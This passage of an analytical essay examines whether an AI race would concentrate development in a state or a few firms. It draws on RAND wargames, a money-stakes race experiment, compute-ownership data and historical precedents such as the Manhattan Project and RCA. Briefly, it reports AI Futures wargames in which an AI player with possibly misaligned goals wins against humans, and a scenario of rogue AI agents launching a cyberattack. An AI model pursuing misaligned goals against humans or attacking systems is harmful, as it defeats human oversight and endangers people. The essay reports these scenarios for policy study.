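Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American companies. They also saw opportunities to give them access to sensitive or even classified data, and wanted a framework for working with the companies as AI became more powerful. The key findings do not mention seizing or merging firms.

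The script made a takeover less necessary because the company was already asking for the government's help. A third turn in which the company rejected the government's terms would have been more revealing, given the later dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Government support could still centralise capability. If one or two leading companies got public money and classified data, the rest of the industry would find it harder to keep up.

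Participants disagreed about how much AGI would benefit whoever got it first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Bypassing them would centralise decisions inside the state even if every company stayed private.

They also disagreed about China. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American AI or slowing down China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. The second group's position is a little surprising, because the players had already been told in the script that China was racing, which in a trust dilemma is a reason to race too. Perhaps they thought diplomacy could still change China's decision, or they doubted the intelligence.

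### How the set-up shapes the result

Everyone in the RAND sessions plays an American official, so nobody responds on China's behalf. The sessions can show how a committee in Washington might react to a Chinese programme, but not how the two countries might each speed up in response to the other.

The organisers influence the American side too. Players are less likely to recommend nationalisation if the staff's list of options leaves it out, and a facilitator can give one idea much more time than another. Chessen, who helped to write the report on Two Moonshots, had argued in print six months earlier against a Manhattan Project for AGI. His view is relevant to reading the report, though nothing suggests that he biased the exercise.

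Other RAND scenarios start from a disaster. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in another *Infinite Potential* report, ran ten exercises with 119 participants in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a third *Infinite Potential* report, describe four runs of a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a cyberattack. A takeover in one of these games would be weak evidence about whether races lead to centralisation, since the disaster alone might explain it.

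The participants in the virus exercises included senior government officials, analysts and subject-matter experts, so their choices are probably a better guide to what Washington would do than students' choices would be. But people who agree to spend two hours on an AGI crisis may take AGI more seriously than their colleagues do, and they risk no money, votes or lives by recommending something drastic. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* says that there have now been hundreds of simulations, and that their purpose is to prepare leaders for disruption caused by advanced AI. A scenario can serve that purpose very well even if it is very unlikely.

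*AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI development might go over the next few years, also draws on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It describes itself as a best guess. Later games by the same team that turn out like the scenario would only weakly confirm it, because they probably share many of its assumptions.

In the AI Futures exercise, which comes from the same group, players represent governments, AI companies, the AI safety community, Europe and the AI itself. The AI player draws its goals at random, and they may be aligned with human interests, misaligned or a mixture. Two of these games show how much the starting assumptions matter. In one, the US executive was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other,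 China had those qualities and would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance, and the AIs won easily.

China had much less leverage than the United States, which may explain the difference, but two games aren't enough to establish that, and the AI's goals may also have differed. The comparison still illustrates how a government could sincerely want restraint but be too weak to bring it about, a possibility that is easy to miss in a payoff table with two identical states.

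Games help identify possibilities like this and the decisions leaders would face first. But the share of games that end in a takeover is not the probability of a takeover, because the organisers choose how each crisis begins. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development* instead asked a panel of 11 forecasters and policy experts for probabilities directly. The panel gave a 34 per cent chance that a project led by the US government would be first to a specified level of AI, if that level was first reached in the United States by 2035.

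### An opponent played by AI

It is hard to assemble a dozen officials often enough to see how much a game's results vary. An AI player would make repetition much easier. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports on a game from November 2025 in which NATO defence attachés dealt with a hypothetical Arctic crisis and an AI system played the opposing state. The designers wanted to find out whether the system could simulate a state credibly. They gave it strategic objectives, institutional influences and thresholds for escalation so that its actions would reflect a consistent national strategy.

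An AI opponent that convinced every attaché might still be a poor guide to how a real government would behave. If designers set a low threshold for escalation, they will probably see more escalation. They could run the same crisis a thousand times and get precise frequencies, but these would describe the AI system and its instructions. The game also simulated a military crisis, so it is evidence about a method for studying AI races rather than about the races themselves.

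### A race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a much simpler race with real money at stake. They recruited people online, matched them in pairs and asked each person to act as a company competing for "technological supremacy". Of the 471 recruits, 340 completed the experiment.

In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. Once they had played five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone further when the race ended won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. Players also earned points in each round. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe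 player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6.

At the end, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30 per cent risk.

The average race should last nine rounds. From this and the payoffs, one can calculate what players would earn on average if they never changed their choice:

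| Maximum risk | Each player, both Safe | Each player, both Unsafe | Unsafe player against Safe | Safe player against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

With a maximum risk of 10 per cent, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever the other player does, and two players who both choose it earn slightly more than two who both avoid it. At 60 and 90 per cent, the payoffs form a trust dilemma.

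Real players can change course during the race, however, and this makes restraint fragile. An occasional unsafe choice can earn a player a lot, even when choosing Unsafe every round would be a terrible idea. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe would win by half a step, with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, and would earn about 99 points on average.

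From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was either 60 or 90 per cent. The difference between 60 and 90 per cent was negligible, at about 0.03 standard deviations, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that people would be more careful at 90. Players' attitude to risk, which the researchers measured by offering a choice of six gambles, had no significant effect on how they played, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

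The 10 per cent group was more reckless than the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a difference that was barely statistically significant. But the researchers added this group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent of the 60 per cent group. When the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer significant.

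The finding in the paper's title comes from analyses that the researchers did not plan in advance. The clearest pattern was that players tended to copy each other. If a rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing it were about 2.4 times as high, so a 50 per cent chance would become about 70 per cent. The preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless overall, gave a weaker result that narrowly missed significance among players who had just chosen Safe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations don't prove that one player's choice caused the other's.

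The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe, but this was significant only in the analysis that included players' first-round choices. When both had just chosen Unsafe, summing the coefficients gives about a fifth higher odds for each step of lead. As their lead grew, leaders seem to have taken fewer risks in careful races but more in reckless ones. This only partly fits Armstrong's model, in which a longer lead always lets the leader be at least as safe.

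In Armstrong's model a disaster is equally bad for every team, whereas in the experiment a setback hurts only the winner. At the highest risk level, a player can therefore do well by staying half a step behind a reckless rival. A country that expected a rival's AI to kill everyone could not protect itself by coming second. The experiment is closer to a race in which the winner may have to recall a faulty product.

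The experiment also doesn't test centralisation. Every race had exactly two companies, which could not merge, and no government could intervene. It doesn't even show that competition made people less careful, because nobody developed the technology without a rival. Some people would need to play alone for comparison. To test centralisation, an experiment would need races with three or more companies, some of which could merge partway through. Letting the second and third companies merge would be particularly useful, to see whether the leader then takes more risks.

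## What cost and compute data show about concentration

An AI developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it afterwards. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide a developer's costs into a very large fixed cost for training a general model, a smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each kind of work, and a low cost for each answer. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing alone used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. A developer with 100 million customers could recover that sum at $1.30 each, but a rival with one million customers would need $130 from each. This advantage of scale is the main economic reason to expect few developers at the frontier.

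### How many firms a market can support

Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* gives the standard account of how many firms can survive in such a market. A cost is sunk if a firm can't get it back by leaving the market. The cost of training a model is mostly sunk, because an outdated model is worth very little.

Ford and Stern (2011), in *Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare*, restate the simplest case. Customers spend a fixed total, S, and N identical firms each decide how much to produce. Under these conditions, 1/N of the price is left over after the cost of serving a customer. The firms together therefore earn S/N above their running costs, and each firm earns S/N². New firms enter until these earnings only just cover the sunk cost of entry, σ:

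S/N² = σ, or, rearranged, N = √(S/σ).

If customers spend $100 billion and entry costs $1 billion, the market supports ten firms. Supporting twenty would require four times as much spending, because margins shrink as firms enter.

Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that spending on compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 3.09 a year over about 15 years. If the cost of entry kept growing at that rate, the ten firms would become:

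| Growth in revenue per year | Firms after two years | Firms after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| 3.09 times | 10 | 10 |
| 4 times | 12.9 | 16.8 |

Rising costs therefore reduce the number of firms only if costs grow faster than revenue. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear which would grow faster. Revenue has since grown surprisingly fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware and models, reports in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold in 2025, then rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. These figures don't suggest that the number of firms is shrinking, but they compare one company's revenue with another's costs, and Anthropic may have won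 some of its customers from rivals.

It is also hard to say how much of a developer's spending is fixed. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the compute needed for this grows with use. But estimates of training costs usually cover only the final run, not the experiments that led to it. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to these experiments, so the fixed cost of staying at the frontier is much higher than those estimates.

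Model costs can't keep tripling every year for long. Korinek and Vipra write that simple extrapolation leads to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. If costs grew by a factor of 3.09 a year from Gemini Ultra's $130 million in 2023, a model would cost about $350 billion in 2030 and $1.1 trillion in 2031. By comparison, world capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 per cent of world output. Epoch AI expects that developers will have to slow the growth of their compute within a few years unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. A slowdown would weaken the pressure on smaller firms, although some might already have left by then.

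### When rivals set the cost

The formula assumes that technology determines the cost of entry, but AI developers partly choose it by deciding how much to spend on a better model. Sutton called such costs endogenous. As the market grows, having the best product becomes more valuable, so firms spend more to build it. Growth then raises the cost of entry instead of making room for new firms.

With the numbers in Ford and Stern's example, the market supports just over three firms when it reaches a size of about 1,000. Beyond that point the firms begin to spend on quality, and their number slowly falls. In a very large market, the equation reduces to

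N + 1/N = 2 + γ/2,

where γ measures how steeply the cost of quality rises. Ford and Stern's γ of 2 gives about 2.6 firms, and a market ten times larger would support no more. With a γ of 10, the result is about 6.9 firms. More firms survive when quality is expensive to improve, because a leader then gains little by outspending the others.

Nobody knows γ for AI. Developers have had to increase training compute about fourfold each year to keep making better models, which suggests that quality is expensive. But quality here means what customers will pay for, and a slightly more reliable model might be worth far more to a company that wants to hand a whole job over to it.

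The theory has reasonable support from other industries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found that minimum concentration was lower in markets with fixed entry costs than in markets where firms could escalate their spending. Minimum concentration also fell faster with market growth where entry costs were fixed.

There is some evidence of escalation in AI too. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI repeatedly updated its models soon after a rival took first place on a popular leaderboard. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI also insisted that investors not back its competitors. Meta made frontier AI a much higher priority in late 2025, offering top researchers enormous pay and promising them "industry-leading levels of compute". This fits the claim about rivalry fairly well, because Meta spent more when it had fallen behind, although it may also have expected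 more demand.

Customers can gain from this escalation even if it leaves fewer firms to choose from. In Ford and Stern's example, quality keeps rising faster than price as the number of firms falls. But their measure covers only what buyers get for their money. Korinek and Vipra also worry about the power a dominant AI company might have over everyone else.

### The case that one firm will pull away

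Korinek and Vipra fear that AI could follow the path of online platforms, where years of loss-making competition ended with one or a few survivors. The comparison is imperfect because people benefit when their friends join a social network, but gain little when somebody else signs up for ChatGPT. Developers do learn from their users' data, but models improve mainly for other reasons, and a lagging firm can catch up if extra data soon stops helping.

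Their more distinctive argument applies the idea of an intelligence explosion to the market. A leader whose private models speed up its own research could eventually gain a monopoly without having much more money or many more customers than its rivals. For this to happen, the leader's gains would have to grow faster than the difficulty of further progress, and faster than rivals can copy its methods. A steadily lengthening lead would be evidence that this was happening.

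A powerful supplier could also use its position against a developer. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while building competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could "strangle" OpenAI. That particular danger has receded because OpenAI now also gets compute from Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon.

The strongest objection to their forecast comes from their own account of the market. In September 2023, they described a market in which GPT-4 was far ahead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Competition had pushed prices so low that leading developers could barely cover their running costs.

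However, low prices don't rule out concentration later. In Sutton's account, firms recover the cost of entry from their margins, so a price war that removes those margins reduces the number of firms the market can support. Some smaller developers had already given up much of their independence by 2024. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff under a $650 million licensing deal, Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising costs were a major reason for these deals.

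Entrants may also pay more for the same work. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, puts a newcomer's cost of running models on chips bought in 2026 at 3.2 times that of an incumbent with older chips. The newcomer's figure includes the price of its chips, while the incumbent's covers only running costs because it has already paid for its chips. The gap matters most in a price war. An incumbent that wants to expand also has to buy new chips at the new price.

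### Who owns the compute and who uses it

Companies have largely replaced governments and universities as the owners of the largest AI supercomputers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Pilz and colleagues, found that the private share of AI supercomputing performance rose from less than 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 to about 15 per cent. Companies are less likely to publish details of their systems, so the real shift may have been larger. Public bodies can still rent private supercomputers, and a shift from public to private ownership doesn't by itself mean fewer owners.

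Estimates of who owns the world's AI chips are better evidence of concentration. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Another summary, on its Substack, gives a rise from about 60 per cent to about two thirds. The levels differ, but both show a modest increase over less than two years.

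Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter of all AI compute, mostly in chips of its own design. Nvidia therefore seems further from a monopoly than is usually assumed. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia controlled 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics processors, but that market excludes Google's chips, which made up about a fifth of all AI compute by the end of 2025.

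Capital spending plans suggest that the same companies will keep growing. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reports that they plan to spend 77 per cent more in 2026 than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. Not all of this is for AI, because much of Amazon's budget goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Nvidia's accounts, however, suggest that other buyers can keep up. In the quarter to January 2026, its five largest customers provided slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, but revenue from the others grew faster.

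Owning compute is different from using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, while Google and Meta divide their chips between frontier models and other work, such as choosing which advertisements to show. Epoch AI estimates what five American developers had available in December 2025, measured as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Share of the five |
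|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

Compute is spread fairly evenly among these five developers. Their concentration index, the sum of their squared shares, is 0.22, close to the 0.20 it would be if their shares were equal. With the most unequal shares that the estimates' intervals allow, the index rises to about 0.28.

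The result depends heavily on which developers the index includes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only the largest US developers, so the calculation leaves out all Chinese firms and smaller developers. The calculation also can't show whether the number of frontier developers is falling, because the data always contain five developers.

The index gives a different result if it covers all AI compute. The five developers had about 38 per cent of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were running at the end of 2025, so they contribute only 0.03 to the index. The five big owners contribute at least 0.11, even if Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle own equal amounts. Worldwide, compute is therefore more clearly concentrated among a few large owners than among a few developers.

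*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a preprint on the AI supply chain, warns against inferring market power directly from numbers like these. A national total may not correspond to any market in which firms compete, and a company can also gain share because it is more efficient. The numbers are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves a large minority of chips in a category called "Other", and weeks or months can pass between a chip's sale and its first use. Converting every chip into H100 equivalents is approximate because chips differ in memory and software as well as speed.

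Compute use may soon become more concentrated. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled. If two developers that together had 20 per cent of the world's compute grew at OpenAI's rate, and the world's total kept tripling each year, their share would reach 40 per cent after about two and a half years and 80 per cent after about five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, and one or two years of data are not enough to establish a trend.

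### Why the lead is still contested

Several developers have remained close in capability. In November 2024 the best OpenAI model had about a 55 per cent chance of beating the best Google model in a comparison judged by users, and a 58 per cent chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. Anthropic had briefly led the leaderboard based on these comparisons that March, and Google that August.

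OpenAI looks more dominant in longer records. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models, an OpenAI model had the top score in March 2023, December 2024, August 2025 and September 2026. This suggests that one company can repeatedly regain the lead even when the lead changes often, though four dates don't show how often other firms led in between.

Open-weight models have trailed the leading models by some distance. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 73 points below the leader on the November 2024 leaderboard, which implies a 40 per cent chance of winning a comparison against it. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) reported Xiaomi's claim of 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 in the same month. These score gaps can't be converted into months without knowing when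 the leading developers passed the same level.

Falling behind can be a reason to publish a model's weights. Korinek and Vipra argue that Meta gave Llama away because it had entered the market late and could not sell a weaker model, and its advertising business did not depend on model sales. Its competitors then had to compete with a free model. But a company will give models away only while it can afford to train them, so rising costs could eventually reduce the supply of open weights.

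Customers have also spread out among developers. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a preprint on the market for running language models, finds that OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 per cent between early 2023 and early 2026. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went from nothing to 13 per cent within 18 months. The concentration index fell from 0.46 to about 0.21. The market would still count as highly concentrated under the 2023 US merger guidelines, which set the threshold at 0.18. The preprint describes a change from a highly to a moderately concentrated market because it uses an older threshold of 0.25.

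Prices have also fallen quickly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4 output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, while making the model faster and better. Part of this came from cheaper chips and more efficient software, which would have cut costs even without competition. Prices close to running costs are therefore better evidence of competition than rapidly falling prices are. The cost of renting chips, however, rose by about 30 per cent in 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic bought more compute.

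Ownership of AI chips can be concentrated while the lead in AI development remains contested, because the owners rent their chips to other developers. Anthropic gets most of its compute from Amazon and Google, although Google develops a competing model. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2. xAI had built these data centres, which are among the world's largest for AI, to train its own models.

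Each of the five developers also has enough compute for large-scale experiments. A developer with the equivalent of a million H100s could train dozens of models the size of GPT-4 at once. Beyond that point, better methods can matter more than another data centre. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* attributes a 63-fold difference in training costs between American and Chinese developers to model design, because it found no significant difference in what they paid for computation. Such a large gap probably also reflects differences in what developers count as a training cost, but cheaper designs still help firms with fewer chips.

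This arrangement lets developers compete but leaves them dependent on the companies that own the chips. If Google stopped renting chips to Anthropic, Anthropic would have to find another supplier in a market with few large owners. The owners currently have good reasons to keep renting, including the income and their investments in the developers. They might stop if they came to believe that the next generation of models would determine who wins the race.

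### How much security policy explains

Military money accounts for very little of this concentration. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If the Pentagon paid all four in full within a year, the total would be $800 million, about 0.2 per cent of what the four largest technology companies spent on capital projects in 2025. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute that year, about 80 times the maximum value of its contract.

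Including other federal research money doesn't change the comparison much, because OpenAI's cloud bill alone was nearly five times the federal non-defence budget for AI research. Segal quotes OpenAI researchers who think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. They work for one of the companies concerned, but the publicly available spending figures are consistent with their view.

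A contract can still be worth more to a developer than the money, because it may bring experience with classified work and a reputation that helps win other customers. These effects could favour some developers over others, but they can't explain why five companies own most of the world's AI chips. Commercial demand, existing cloud businesses and the high cost of new data centres, rather than security policy, explain most of that concentration.

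Some security policies may spread compute more widely. The United States set aside more than $50 billion for domestic chip research and manufacturing in 2022, partly to make its supply chain more resilient, and the European Union followed with €43 billion in 2023. Korinek and Vipra think such subsidies could diversify the supply of chips. Governments can also provide their own compute or restrict exports of finished models, but their clearest effect on who holds compute has so far come from chip controls.

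US export controls limit which AI chips companies can sell to China. Nvidia responded by designing weaker versions for Chinese customers, including the H800 and later the H20. When the US tightened its rules on the H20, official Nvidia exports to China paused. The US has since tightened its rules on chips rented abroad, but by April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export the more advanced H200 to China. In August 2026 Nvidia still assumed no data-centre revenue from China in its sales forecast, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*.

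Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI says their share had fallen over time. Segal gives a figure of 15 per cent for May 2025, but he measures the performance of large chip clusters, while Epoch AI counts the chips sold and groups them by their owner's country. Epoch AI also leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

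Smuggling probably doesn't change the result. By one estimate, smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Even if all of them were H100s, 100,000 would be only 0.5 per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Compute rented abroad is harder to dismiss, because nobody has published a reliable total.

The fall in China's share fits the US-China Commission's judgement that export controls are the main reason the country lags in compute. But the share would also have fallen if Chinese companies had increased their spending more slowly than American ones. The ownership data are also weak for the years before 2023. The pause in Nvidia's exports after the H20 rules is better evidence of the controls' effect, since it followed directly from a change in policy.

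A rough estimate of the controls' effect on worldwide concentration assumes that without them Chinese companies would have owned 15 per cent of the world's compute instead of 5, that manufacturers could not have made more chips, and that everyone else would have had proportionally fewer. The five large American owners' share would then have been about 64 per cent instead of 71. Under these assumptions, the controls would account for most of China's weakness in compute but only a small part of the American companies' dominance.

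The controls have also changed the Chinese market. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, measured by the chips' rated speed, which may overstate their real performance. Losing access to Nvidia's best chips gave Chinese customers a reason to buy from Huawei, and their purchases gave Huawei more revenue to spend on improving its chips. The controls may therefore have helped Huawei become a supplier that could make later controls less effective.

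Chinese developers have meanwhile kept producing competitive models, as DeepSeek's 13 per cent share of the market for running language models indicates. DeepSeek's models are open-weight and can run elsewhere, so not all of its customers use Chinese chips. The controls have therefore limited China's compute more clearly than its models. If large-scale H200 sales begin, a quick recovery in China's share of compute would suggest that the controls had been keeping it down, rather than a lack of Chinese money or demand.

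## What earlier strategic technologies show

The US government has taken charge of important technologies before, sometimes by owning them and more often by helping one private company. Five questions help compare these cases: what the rivalry was, who paid, whether the number of developers fell, who gained control, and whether anyone later loosened that control.

| Technology | Rivalry | Who paid | Number of developers | Who gained control | Later loosened? |
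|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | US against Germany, then the Soviet Union | Federal government | No private industry existed | The Army, then a civilian commission | Yes, for power reactors, from 1954 |
| Long-distance radio | US against Britain | General Electric and partners | Fell, then rose | RCA | Yes, from the 1920s |
| Telephones | US against the Soviet Union | AT&T and its customers | Stayed low | AT&T, under regulation | Yes, after 1982 |
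| Weapons | Fading after the Cold War | Federal government | Fell | A few large contractors with one main buyer | No |
| Microchips | US against the Soviet Union | Government first, then private buyers | Rose | No single body | Little to loosen |
| Cryptography | US agencies against foreign targets | Mostly private firms | Rose | No single body, though exports needed a licence | Yes, in 2000 |
| Communications satellites | US against the Soviet Union | Member countries | One main international system | Intelsat, under American leadership | Yes, from the 1980s |

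These cases are a biased sample. People write about the Manhattan Project because the state took complete control, and about cryptography because the state tried to restrict it and failed. Technologies that armies wanted but governments did not try to control attract less attention, so the share of these cases that ended in a state monopoly can't be used to estimate the probability that AI will. The cases are more useful for showing how states gain control, though that is also poorly understood. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists how private firms typically develop security technology among its open research questions.

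### The atomic monopoly

The US Army took over American work on an atomic bomb in 1942, when many of the scientists feared that Germany would build one first. There was no private nuclear industry for the government to merge or seize. Companies such as DuPont built and ran plants under contract, but the government paid for everything and decided what to do with the product.

In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found German papers which showed that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but work on it did not slow down. The war with Japan gave the project another purpose, so this isn't clear evidence against the claim that rivalry drives speed. It does suggest that a project can continue after the fear that prompted it has gone.

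The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the programme to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. *Nuclear Power*, a law review article, describes the result as a government monopoly at the heart of the technology, because the state would own all special nuclear material, including any not yet produced. The Act also provided for helping private research (U.S. Congress, 1946). According to the Nuclear Museum, its aims included "strengthening free competition in private enterprise", even though private companies could not own nuclear fuel under the Act.

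The monopoly did not stop other countries from building the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. The 1946 Act cut Britain, a wartime partner, off from American nuclear research, but Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954, when it let companies own reactors under licence. *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia article, gives two main reasons. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953, so extreme secrecy had lost much of its purpose, and Republicans on the congressional committee had always favoured private ownership. The government owned the fuel until 1964 and never gave up the weapons, which had no commercial use.

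### How large the Manhattan and Apollo programmes were

Chessen and Martell put the cost of each programme at 0.4 per cent of national output a year, which is right for the most expensive years but too high for an average year. The Manhattan Project spent about $1.9 billion by mid-1945, while American output from 1942 to 1945 was roughly $820 billion, so the project averaged about 0.23 per cent of output.

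The calculation for the peak years, and for AI today, uses rounded figures for national output:

| Spending | Amount | US output that year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.94 billion | $220 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1966 | $3 billion | $815 billion | 0.4% |
| Four largest technology companies, 2025 | $410 billion | $30.6 trillion | 1.3% |
| The same companies' plans, 2026 | $725 billion | $32 trillion | 2.3% |
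| OpenAI's planned compute, 2026 | $50 billion | $32 trillion | 0.2% |

The four companies therefore plan to spend nearly six times as large a share of American output as either programme did at its peak. Even if only half of that money went on AI in the United States, the share would be 1.1 per cent.

No single developer outspends the old programmes by as much as the four companies do together. A state project on the Manhattan scale, at 0.4 per cent of output, would cost about $128 billion in 2026. That is two and a half times OpenAI's planned compute budget, but less than a fifth of what the four companies plan to spend. To gather most of the country's frontier compute, the state would therefore have to take or rent what companies already own.

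In 1942, no company had a commercial atomic business to lose. AI developers, like early radio companies, had private investors and millions of paying customers before any state project existed, so a government that wanted control would have to bargain with them or override them.

### The Navy and RCA

In 1919 the British Marconi company wanted exclusive use of General Electric's Alexanderson alternator, the best available transmitter for long-distance radio. Howeth (1963), in *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America*, recounts that Marconi offered just over $3 million for 24 of them. Britain already dominated the world's undersea cables, and American naval officers feared that it would dominate radio too.

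Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, wanted the government to own radio but doubted he could convince Congress. Two of his officers, Bullard and Hooper, preferred a private American monopoly. They met GE's directors in New York that April and appealed to their patriotism. According to an account in Radio Broadcast, Owen Young of GE became convinced that going ahead with the British would be unpatriotic. The directors broke off the talks with the British, which left GE with a machine that had cost over $1 million to develop and had no ready market.

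The officers then helped GE plan an American company that would use the machine. Together they drafted a charter giving the company a monopoly, which the Navy would urge Congress to grant. Daniels hesitated to approve the charter because it seemed to create a monopoly, so GE went ahead without it. GE bought out the British shareholders in Marconi's American subsidiary, whose business passed in 1919 to the new Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Foreigners could vote no more than 20 per cent of RCA's shares, every director had to be an American citizen, and a naval officer attended board meetings to present the government's views.

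RCA gained a near-monopoly on American long-distance radio without a special law or public money. The Navy pressed GE and AT&T to share their patents, because without an agreement nobody could legally make the three-element vacuum tube that modern radio needed. AT&T bought shares in RCA in 1920. Westinghouse tried to compete, but found that RCA had already made agreements with the foreign operators Westinghouse needed, and it joined RCA in 1921.

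Before the end of 1920, Hooper was complaining about RCA, the company he had helped to create. RCA refused to sell tubes to rival operators, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. Its staff also tended to tell the Navy what equipment it could have. The Navy had an officer at RCA's board meetings, which gave it information and a voice but evidently not control.

RCA's hold weakened when the public began to buy radios. Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923, far more than RCA could supply, and many new manufacturers entered the business. RCA sued some of them, but by 1927 it was licensing reputable competitors on fairer terms. The Justice Department brought an antitrust case in 1930, and two years later GE and Westinghouse agreed to give up their stakes. Howeth, a retired Navy captain, blames RCA's managers for the trouble, but the Navy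 itself had asked for a monopoly and encouraged the patent agreement.

### The Defense Department and AT&T

AT&T already had its monopoly when the Defense Department came to its aid. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate the telephone company from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. According to Greene (1983), in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, the president of AT&T's research laboratories asked the Defense Secretary in 1952 to help get the case suspended until the Korean War was over, but the Attorney General refused.

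The Eisenhower administration was more receptive to AT&T. In 1953 its Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, sent the new Attorney General a letter that AT&T had prepared. In it he argued that losing Western Electric would disrupt critical defence projects and be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

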